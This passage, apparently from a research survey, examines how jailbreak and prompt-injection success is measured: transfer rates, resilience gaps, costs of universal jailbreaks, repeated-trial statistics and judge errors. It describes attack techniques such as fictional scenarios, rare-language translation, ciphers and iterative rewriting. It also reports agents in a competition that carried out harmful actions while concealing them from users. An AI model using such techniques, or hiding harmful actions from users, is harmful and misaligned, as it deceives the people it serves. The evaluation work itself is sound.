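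Ranking targets' safety by transfer success rate is circular, because prompts then transfer better to weak targets by definition. A well-defended target that shares an unusual flaw with the source would also count as weak, even though a transfer study should detect such cases. Classifying targets by safety training avoids this, but outsiders often don't know how a closed model was trained, and Meade and colleagues couldn't tell whether the kind of training or the amount made their models resistant. Testing targets with plain requests and direct attacks is better, but the two tests can give different results.

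### When plain requests and attacks disagree

Timm and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI tested the same four models with and without attacks. They sent each model 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten responses was harmful. They also put together 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, in addition to the 500 that an expert chose. As before, a universal jailbreak is one that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area.

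| Model | Plain requests answered | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe on plain requests, but Gemini is much easier to jailbreak. Recognising an openly harmful request is easier than recognising the same request in disguise. The copy of Llama-2 that Meade and colleagues trained also refused nearly every plain request, but direct attacks on it quickly succeeded.

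*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a model's most likely response to a prompt may be a refusal while harmful responses remain quite likely. Its measure of how easily a model can reach these harmful responses distinguishes between models with identical attack success rates.

Scores on plain requests also depend on which requests are used. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models from late 2025, where 1 is the best. They ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleSafetyTests (0.98 against 0.97) but much lower on HarmBench (0.47 against 0.65). A transfer study should therefore measure how often the target refuses the plain versions of the requests used in the attacks.

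Direct attacks come closer to what a transfer study needs, but giving every model the same attack budget doesn't guarantee that each is tested equally hard. Search methods that use a model's weights can't run on closed models, and a method may suit one model better than another. Using several methods and reporting the result for each would help.

Much less testing may be enough to estimate the safety level. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared models by the content of their responses and used results from 50 models to predict attack success rates for others. Given a new model's responses to only five prompts, their best method was off by about 11 percentage points on average.

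They also found that responses to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. Models that behave alike therefore tend to be about equally easy to jailbreak, so a study that finds more transfer between similar models should check that the similar pairs aren't just pairs of weak models. Angell and colleagues measured similarity using internal representations rather than responses, but their results could have the same confound.

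### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers, runs a benchmark family called AILuminate that compares results with and without attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) define the resilience gap as

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

For version 0.5, they took 1,200 plain requests in twelve hazard categories and applied each of a set of publicly known attacks to every request. The same judge scored the responses with and without the attacks. Across 39 open text models, the average safe-response rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Goel and colleagues call this a 19.81% reduction, but MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* correctly gives it in percentage points. The relative fall is about 25%. In a smaller test with two attacks on five models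 that also accept images, the average rate fell by 25.27 percentage points.

The benchmark also gives each model one of five grades, based on how its rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference model. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists "Good" as 7.7% to 23.1% and "Fair" as 23.1% to 46.3%. All 39 models scored lower under attack, but four kept their grade, while 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. MLCommons states elsewhere that none of the 39 had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating, which is true of the scores but not of the grades. Grades can mislead because a model stays "Good" if its unsafe rate rises from 8% to 23%, but drops to "Fair" if the rate rises from 23% to 24%.

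The average gap depends heavily on which attacks are included. Nearly every attack lowered at least one model's safe-response rate by more than 30 points, and nearly every attack also made at least one model safer. Since all attacks count equally, adding weak ones reduces the gap. An attacker who knew which attack worked best on a given model could do far more damage than the average suggests. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) adds that benchmarks such as AILuminate and HarmBench use only one message per conversation, which understates the risk from attackers who keep trying.

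The judge may also distort the gap. Goel and colleagues checked it against known answers on attacked versions of the requests, and it marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would have scored about 30% unsafe on the plain requests, but the actual average was 20%. The judge seems to make fewer such errors on plain requests, in which case some of the gap comes from the judge rather than the models.

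### Equal rates under attack, different gaps

Suppose that two targets each receive 100 requests, first in plain form and then with a transferred attack:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 5 | 30 |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 40 | 40 |
| Resilience gap | 35 points | 10 points |

Both targets have a transfer success rate of 40%. A has the larger gap only because it is safer without an attack, so judging safety by the gap would wrongly make B look better defended. The gap estimates how much the attack lowered a target's safe-response rate, and it can't exceed the target's rate without an attack.

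The gap is also a net figure. On A, the attack may have added 35 unsafe responses to the original five. On B, it may also have added 35, while causing B to refuse 25 requests it had answered without the attack. In that case, the attack overcame the same number of refusals on both targets, but the gaps are 35 and 10 points. Goel and colleagues therefore count changes in each direction, and a transfer study can do the same if it keeps the results for each request.

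Using AILuminate's score under attack as the safety level would bring back some of the circularity. Its attacks are public techniques that people mostly developed on other models, so a low score may itself result from transfer. The attacks used to measure the safety level should at least differ in kind from those in the transfer study.

### Version 1.0

Maple and colleagues published version 1.0 in October 2026. They tested eight open models with eleven attacks, and the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the average gap for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Three of those five were safer under attack.

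A model may appear safer under attack because it resists well, because it can't understand the disguised request, or because it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak. The result could also depend on the judge or on how the models generate text. Maple and colleagues recommend checking capability scores too, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the fall from 19.81 to 7.57 points doesn't show that models became more resilient. The team chose the new requests by running about 12,000 public requests on twelve models, keeping those that led to at least two unsafe responses, and then favouring the ones that most models had handled safely. This selection leaves room for an attack to make responses less safe, but it also means the 11.08% doesn't estimate how often models answer harmful requests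 in general.

Version 1.0 also has a source model among its targets. To choose settings for each attack, the team compared success rates on three models, one of which was Qwen2.5-7B. They had planned to exclude such models from the test but discovered the overlap only after running it. One attack had also used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts. If R is the model's rate of unsafe responses under attack, dropping that attack would lower the rate by at most

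(1 − R) / 10

which comes to 6 percentage points if R is 40%. But this limit covers only the attack that used Qwen2.5-7B to write prompts. The choice of settings could have raised the model's rate for all eleven attacks, and because it is one of only three smaller models, their average gap of 21 points may be too high as well.

### The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues measure safety in dollars instead. They estimate how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The cost is roughly

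price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost is more than $14,200. This cost can keep rising as models become harder to attack, whereas a success rate would be close to zero for both Claude and GPT.

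However, it can't rank models on which the search finds no working jailbreak. After 1,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such jailbreaks work. The $14,200 is calculated from that limit, so doubling the number of failed attempts would roughly double that figure even if the model stayed the same. The estimate also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to be more effective on the most robust models.

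The amounts also depend on other assumptions. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24. The paper gives a more detailed estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. This rises to $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full, with no quick check first. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices, because it stays the same under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

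Safeguards explain only part of the difference in cost. The search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, but the cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times lower on Grok. The rest of the difference presumably comes from what each provider charges and how much text each model produces. If a provider cut its prices, its model would look less secure by this measure.

The announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested. A jailbreak needed to work in only one area to count as universal, and the random search found none that were universal for biology on any of the four models. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because human reviewers found that the judge missed a third of the successful biology attacks. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average, below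 the 75% threshold. The test can still find such jailbreaks, since the expert's set included ten that were universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

### Requests that aren't really harmful

All these measures assume that a safe model should refuse the base requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the requests in use are harmless. Without an attack, success rates on the 160 requests they examined ranged from 31% for Llama-2-7B to 52% for Vicuna-7B, but reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

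If 30% of the requests were harmless and both models answered all of those, Llama-2 would have answered about 1% of the harmful ones and Vicuna about 31%. Vicuna would then be more than 20 times as unsafe as Llama-2 on harmful requests, although it seems less than twice as unsafe in the original figures. Harmless requests also shrink the resilience gap, because a model answers them with or without an attack. A model that wrongly refuses them gets a better safety score even though it is less useful.

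Checking the requests before testing is useful. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate whether each of half of their 360 requests was realistic and clearly harmful. The experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate uses. The team also asked the four models to classify every request, and only one of the 1,440 ratings was "harmless". But they counted a blocked or refused classification as "harmful", so this check reveals little about the requests if the provider's filter stops nearly everything.

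### The target as deployed

A closed model usually comes with other safeguards. When Timm and colleagues sent their plain requests to Claude Fable 5, a filter blocked every one before the model could respond. Claude's perfect score on these requests is therefore due to the filter and doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

Filters may also explain some differences between areas of misuse. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they blocked 97% to 100% of the plain biology requests but at most 3% in any other area. The random search found universal jailbreaks on Gemini in all four other areas and none in biology. But blocking requests can't fully explain a model's safety. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked at most 20% of requests about chemistry, explosives, or radiological and nuclear weapons, yet the search found no universal jailbreaks in those areas. GPT's safety training, or a filter that checks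 its responses, probably accounts for most of its safety there.

A researcher who wants to know whether two models share a weakness has to separate the model from the filter, although an attacker cares only whether the whole product fails. Suppose a tester sends 100 transferred prompts, a filter blocks 80, and 10 of the other 20 succeed. The transfer success rate is 10%, but the model failed on half of the prompts it received. The filter probably removed the most obviously harmful prompts, so those 20 aren't a random sample and 50% isn't the rate for an unfiltered model either. Still, reporting blocks and refusals separately at least shows that a filter was involved. Helm and colleagues reached 82 models through a service that forwards requests to many providers, and they counted provider blocks and empty responses as refusals. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it can make a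 model look safer because of a filter or a technical fault.

A similar problem comes from system prompts, the standing instructions that developers often give a model and that users can't see. Helm and colleagues ran one small model with 100 different system prompts and treated the results as 100 separate systems. Timm and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces, so their results may not apply to the chat apps built on the same models.

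Providers can also change a model or its filters during a study. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of the expert's jailbreaks that were universal for biology fell from ten to zero, while the counts in other areas stayed about the same or rose. If a provider made such a change without renaming the model, a tester who ran one source's prompts before it and another's afterwards might think the first source was better. Running prompts from all sources in random order and repeating a few at the end would help catch such a change. Names can be unreliable in other ways too. Maple and colleagues at first missed the overlap with Qwen2.5-7B, partly because the hosting company offered a compressed version under a slightly different name.

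Patches for published attacks also cause problems. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They give several possible reasons, including newer models, different definitions of success and poor transfer from the models on which the attacks were developed. They keep their own attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. But their plain requests come from a public set, and training on those could make a model safer on plain requests but no safer under attack, which would widen the resilience gap.

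Two controls would help identify a patch. A tester can compare the published prompt with a newly worded one that uses the same technique. If only the new one works, the developer has probably blocked the old wording without fixing the weakness. The tester can also put a harmless request into the published prompt. If the target refuses that too, it is reacting to the form of the attack rather than the request.

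## Repeated trials: number of tries, stability and controllability

A target that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the next try, because most models generate text partly at random. Testers must therefore decide how many times to send each prompt and how many successes to require. These choices can affect the result more than the attack does. In the replay of the 2025 competition, for example, most models approached a 100% failure rate after ten queries per scenario.

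### One success or ten

Suppose that a prompt succeeds on a target with probability p on every try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in K tries (any-of-K) and the chance that all K succeed (all-of-K) are

any-of-K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

all-of-K = p^K

Two targets with the same average success rate can give very different results under these rules:

| | One try | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
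|---|---|---|---|
| Target A: every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| Target B: a fifth of the requests always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An attacker who can keep trying will get almost anything from A but only a fifth of the requests from B. An attacker who needs a prompt to work every time will prefer B. Which target looks more vulnerable can also depend on the number of tries. If A's rate were 10% instead of 20%, A would look half as vulnerable as B on one try but about three times as vulnerable on ten (65% against 20%).

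It is therefore a mistake to put a target's average success rate into the formulas. If some requests are easier than others, the result will be too high for any-of-K and too low for all-of-K. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gets round this by assuming that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. A tester can estimate both from a few tries per request. Then

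any-of-K = 1 − B(α, β + K) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 4, the average is still 20%, but any-of-10 is 71%, between A and B. The assumption becomes risky for large K. A beta distribution has no requests with a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%, even on a target like B that never answers most requests.

With enough stored responses, a tester doesn't need to assume a distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses the fact that if s of M stored responses to a request were successes, the chance that a random K of them include at least one success is exactly

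any-of-K = 1 − C(M − s, K) / C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from M. With five successes among 100 responses, any-of-10 is 42%. This works only if the tester keeps sampling after the first success, which many attack programs don't do.

The tries also have to differ from one another. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the attack sent the same prompt every time to a target at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred responses differed only through small irregularities in how the software processed requests in batches, so the experiment had far fewer than a hundred real tries. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries, which was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments.

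### Asking again without an attack

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses per request for their own attack but only one for a rival attack, which gave theirs a large advantage. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Their attack changed the sampling settings, such as the temperature, and they concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this on two sizes of Llama-2 by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 success rate rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough with 49 tries. The extra success therefore came from combining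 varied responses with many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give the rival attack 392 tries too, using prompts from different steps of its 500-step search.

They also tested repetition alone by sampling 50 responses from Llama-2-7B to each of the 160 requests from Junjie Chu and colleagues, without modifying the requests. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% that Chu and colleagues reported for a single try. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

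The 83% isn't directly comparable with those figures, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They also set the temperature to 2.0, well above normal use, and some of the 160 requests weren't really harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, with 50 clearly harmful requests and 100 responses to each. With one try per request, Llama-2-7B answered none of them. With 100 tries, the success rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge. An informal manual check gave about 42%.

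Some of these successes are probably judging errors, which also add up over repeated tries. But the manual check suggests that repetition does get harmful answers from a model that refuses every request the first time.

A transfer study that tries each prompt several times should therefore try the plain request the same number of times, as Luo and Han did with 15 tries.

### Giving every attack the same number of tries

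In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that puts the request into a fixed fictional scenario and one that repeatedly rewrites it. The fictional scenario got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When both attacks got at most five responses per request, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

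They point out that the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. They used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the experiment. Still, the result for the fictional scenario shows why the any-of-K formula needs care. If every request had a 32% chance of success per try, at least one of five tries would have succeeded for about 85% of requests. The actual figure was 66%, as one would expect if the scenario worked much better for some requests than for others.

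He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every attack the same budget of target calls, meaning responses from the target. Refusals and blocked responses count towards the budget, as do several responses returned together. Instead of a single rate, the tester reports the share of requests broken within each number of calls up to the limit. They did this for 11 attacks, and these are the results for two of them on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 requests:

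| Attack | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which refines prompts with another language model | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N, which tries random variations | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

TAP is better with few calls, and Best-of-N is better with many. The average in the last column counts a failure as 100 calls, so it reflects both how quickly an attack works and how often it fails.

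He and colleagues chose target calls because outsiders can count them on any model and because providers limit them. Someone who sends many harmful prompts may also lose their account. But the measure leaves out other factors, such as the length of the responses and the work of writing a prompt by hand. One hand-written template succeeded on 62% of the requests with a single call, a higher rate than Best-of-N reached with ten calls, but the call count doesn't include the work of writing the template.

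This omission matters even more for transfer. TAP is a direct attack, because it rewrites its prompts after seeing the target's responses. A transferred attack can spend hundreds of search steps on the source model without calling the target, so it will appear to take very little effort if only target calls are counted. Counting only those calls is reasonable for judging how likely the attacker is to be noticed, but not for judging how much work the attack takes. He et al. record calls to the attacker's own helper model separately, and a transfer study could do the same for calls to the source.

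An equal budget of tries also helps when comparing targets, and would have prevented the uneven comparison between PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment. The tester should also specify whether the tries are new responses to the same prompt or responses to different prompts from the source, because the first shows how consistently the target refuses one prompt and the second shows how many ways the source has provided to get past the refusal.

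### The spread over variants

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of search rounds or the wording of a template, and researchers often publish only the result for the best ones. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two further figures. One compares the best variant with the average:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

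It is 0 if all variants work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The other figure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

They tested nine variants of PAIR, an attack that refines prompts in conversation with the target, by combining three templates with one to three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 69% of 100 requests and the average was 39.7%, so the sensitivity was 0.425. The three templates together, with three rounds each, succeeded on 88%.

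Union coverage is an any-of-K rate, so it cannot fall as the tester adds variants. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal interpret the increase from 69% to 88% as a sign that the templates work on different requests, but their figures support this only weakly. With three rounds, the templates had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes had been independent, the templates would together have covered 93% of the requests, so their successes overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. Running the best template three times might also have added many new successes, but the experiment ran each variant only once. Evidence that different templates expose different weaknesses would require their union to cover more requests than the same number of runs of the best template.

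Variant sensitivity depends on which variants the tester includes. For an attack that hides requests in a cipher, 36 variants tested on Mistral-7B had a best success rate of 81%, a mean of 15.9% and a sensitivity of 0.80. Fifteen of the variants never succeeded, and excluding them would raise the mean to 27% and lower the sensitivity to 0.66. The best variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so it didn't encode the request at all. Mistral's tendency to answer may have contributed more to the 81% than the cipher did, and testing unencoded requests would help to settle this.

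In a transfer study, the tester should choose the variant that works best on the source model, as an attacker would have to. The tester should then report that variant's success rate on each target and the spread of the other variants' rates.

### New responses and new verdicts

A result is stable if it hardly changes when the tester repeats the test. Repeating the test can mean getting a new response to the same prompt, scoring the same response again with the judge, or building the whole attack again. A result can be stable under one kind of repetition but not another.

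Responses to the same request often differ even without an attack. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on 876 plain harmful requests, each tried under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83% of the time, but for 32% of the requests, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even rare exceptions could produce a share that large, since a 2% chance of an exception in each response would give about a third of the requests at least one in 20 tries. About 14% of the requests were substantially unstable. Some of the changes may come from the judge, since the share of requests with changed verdicts was 27% under a different judge.

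Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that a model will respond identically each time it gets the same prompt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Differently worded responses can still get the same verdict on whether an attack succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how often that verdict would change.

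The main part of their study concerns the judge. They propose an all-of-K metric, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict every time. They ran four attacks on five open models, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

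The drop vanished when the judge ran at temperature zero, so the judge's randomness must have caused all of it. The judge also seems to have assessed the same response ten times. If the target had produced a new response for each verdict, some would presumably have been harmless, and the rate would have fallen even with a deterministic judge. These results mainly show how reliable the judge is, although the study presents the metric as a test of whether a jailbreak works reliably. Applying the same rule to ten new responses would test the jailbreak's reliability.

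At a judge temperature of 1, the effect was much larger. The ten-verdict rate for one attack was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero. (The study's introduction describes this as the judge's temperature inflating the success rate, but in its results the rate goes down.)

Monteuuis and colleagues say that a single verdict overstates success, but whether it does depends on what the tester wants to know. In their example, the judge always marks seven of ten responses as harmful and marks the other three, which are borderline, as harmful half the time. With one verdict each, the success rate averages 85% but can be anything from 70% to 100% on a given run. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row gives almost exactly 70%, which is more stable but treats every borderline response as harmless. This rule can also exclude clearly harmful responses, because if the judge marks each of them as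 harmful 95% of the time, only 60% will pass. Averaging the verdicts would reduce the noise without making the standard stricter. A deterministic judge is simpler still, although it will repeat its mistakes every time.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study seems to have used very few requests. The text mentions ten, with five runs of each attack, but an appendix gives 1,000. Ten is more plausible because the requests are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. With ten requests, one changed result moves the success rate for a run by 10 percentage points.

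Repeated trials can also help while someone is building an attack. When Monteuuis and colleagues accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, the prompts scored 12 to 30 points higher when later tested under the ten-verdict rule. This kind of filter should also reduce the number of lucky successes, which made competition attacks fail when rerun. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, nearly all of them poor, saving every attempt that worked once led to a rerun rate of about 50%. If each attack had to work twice before being saved, about 13 good attacks and almost no poor ones would remain, and the rerun rate would be close to 80%. If a transfer study confirms its prompts on the source model in this way, fewer of them will fail on the target because their success on the source was luck.

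### Rebuilding the attack

Automated searches involve chance too, and two runs on the same source can produce prompts of very different quality. Yang and colleagues ran each search three times for *Guiding not Forcing*. These are the means and standard deviations of the success rates, in per cent, with Llama-3 as the source:

| Model | Baseline attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (source) | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 85.2 ± 0.3 |
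| Qwen2 | 31.5 ± 15.6 | 87.5 ± 1.7 |
| Vicuna | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 88.2 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 ± 17.9 | 72.2 ± 7.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 24.0 ± 7.0 | 58.8 ± 22.3 |
| Llama-2 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 21.0 ± 7.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 13.5 ± 4.9 |
| Gemma | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 10.7 ± 9.9 |

Yang and colleagues say their attack is more stable on both source and target models. The deviation fell from 27.6 points to 0.3 on the source model. Results on the target models are mixed, since the deviation fell on three and rose on the other four.

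On three of those four, the baseline seemed stable mainly because it hardly ever worked. A success rate can't be negative, so three runs averaging 0.3% vary most when two are at zero and one is at 0.9%, which gives a standard deviation of about half a point. The new attack's deviation of 9.9 points on Gemma would have been impossible for the baseline. Dividing each deviation by its mean gives a fairer comparison for low rates, and by that measure the new attack was somewhat more stable than the baseline on Llama-2, GPT-4 and Gemma. Rates close to 100% also limit the deviation, but that doesn't explain the improved stability on the source model, where three runs averaging 85.2% could have had a deviation of up to about 25 points.

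Yi is the exception, because the baseline's success rate on it was high enough to vary much more than it did. The new attack was less stable on Yi in both absolute and relative terms. This may be chance, because three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. With Llama-2 as the source, the standard deviation on Yi was 13.1 points for the baseline and 3.1 for the new attack. The new attack had a higher deviation on only two targets in that experiment, and the baseline's success rate on both was 2.5% or less.

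The three prompts from the new attack worked almost equally well on Llama-3, the source model, so nobody could have predicted from those results how differently they would perform on Yi. A team that had run the search only once might have reported a transfer rate to Yi of 40% or 80%. Showing that a transfer result is stable therefore requires building several prompts and trying all of them on every target, because repeating the test on the source isn't enough.

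The average success rate can stay stable while individual results change. If two rebuilt attacks each succeed on half of the requests, they may succeed on the same half or on opposite halves. Reporting how often a request gets the same result from both would distinguish these cases and show how much an attacker could gain by building the attack again.

### Controllability

An attack may succeed without producing what the attacker specified. A chatbot may give a harmful answer in the wrong form, or an agent may take a harmful action but tell the user about it. Yang and colleagues call an attack controllable if the responses follow the attacker's specification. They say that removing unnecessary constraints from the search makes attacks more controllable on both the source model and the target models.

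Their evidence is a set of examples. For one question, they show responses from the source and five targets. With the new attack, all six responses open with the words the researchers specified. With the baseline, some targets refuse or say that the text makes no sense, and others give a harmful answer that begins differently. Yang and colleagues say that this pattern is consistent, but they don't give a rate, so we can't tell how often the new attack fails to control the response. The comparison also favours the new attack, because only its prompts include instructions on how to begin. The opening is also a weak test of control, since a response can begin as specified without continuing as the attacker wants.

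A rate would be easy to calculate from the same data:

controllability = successes that meet the specification / all successes

Dividing by successes rather than by all attempts keeps controllability separate from the attack success rate. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of requests and meets the specification in 40% of those cases, while another succeeds on 30% and meets it in 90%. The first has twice the success rate, but the second produces the specified result slightly more often (27% of requests against 24%). If the test for success includes the specification, controllability will always be 100%. Reports of controllability should also give the number of successes, because it can be small. With a T-ASR of 13.5% on GPT-4, Yang and colleagues would have had only about 27 successes per run.

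The 2026 prompt-injection competition measured something similar. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the specified harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always that the message gave the user no sign of the attack, and another was sometimes that it gave a false explanation.

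Dziemian and colleagues report both results for each model. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those actions also met the criteria for the message, giving an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions met the criteria. Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus, but attacks on it fully succeeded 17 times as often because a larger share of its harmful actions met the criteria.

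A model's resistance to harmful actions doesn't reliably predict the second rate, the share of harmful actions that met the criteria. Among the Claude models, this share fell as the models became harder to attack, from 42% for Haiku 4.5 to 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5. Among Amazon's models, it was higher for Nova 2 Lite (38%) than for the more vulnerable Nova 1 Premier (33%). A tester therefore has to measure control separately from the success rate.

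These shares depend on the passing score, which the organisers set at 7 from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune on this data. They also come from the original attempts, in which people could adjust an attack to the model they were attacking, so the shares don't show whether an attack that controls one model also controls another. Replaying the saved attacks on new targets and recording both verdicts would show how often an attack that still triggers the harmful action also keeps it hidden from the user.

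## Scoring the same responses with different judges

A judge that gives the same response the same verdict every time can still be wrong. If its errors differ between target models, they can make two equally safe models look different or hide a real difference.

### What each judge counts as a success

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases from a fixed list and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Safety warnings, changes of subject and gibberish can therefore be counted as successes. The judge can also miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

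A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so what it counts as a successful attack depends on the labels. The HarmBench classifier checks whether a response carries out the requested behaviour. Another, by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each response a risk score, which may not closely track whether the response answers the request.

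A general language model can also judge responses by following a written rubric. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) asks whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, and ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5, which fails if a success must score above 0.5. A refusal always scores zero, because the rubric's designers noticed that a model answering an irrelevant question could do well on the other two ratings. A response with no specific help also counts as a refusal. But the rubric rewards answers that sound convincing, and a convincing answer may be incorrect.

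For agents, a program can check whether a specified action took place, such as an email reaching the attacker's address. This leaves little room for interpretation, but the program misses any harm that its author didn't anticipate. It also can't easily detect whether the agent warned the user, so the 2026 prompt-injection competition added a language model as a second judge.

Researchers usually check other judges against human labels. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a procedure in which four experts score each response. The response counts as harmful if all four say it is, and a senior reviewer decides if only three agree. This would be far too expensive for the two million responses in Angell and colleagues' matrix. Human judges also need a definition of success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, counted a response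 as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model. They used three judges: refusal phrases, Huang and colleagues' classifier, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. These are some of the success rates, in per cent of the 150 combinations of request and model:

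| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

The translation attack puts the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the response back into English. It ranks first of the eight attacks when scored by refusal phrases and last when scored by the rubric. The team read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the refusal-phrase method counts them as successes, although they give the attacker nothing new.

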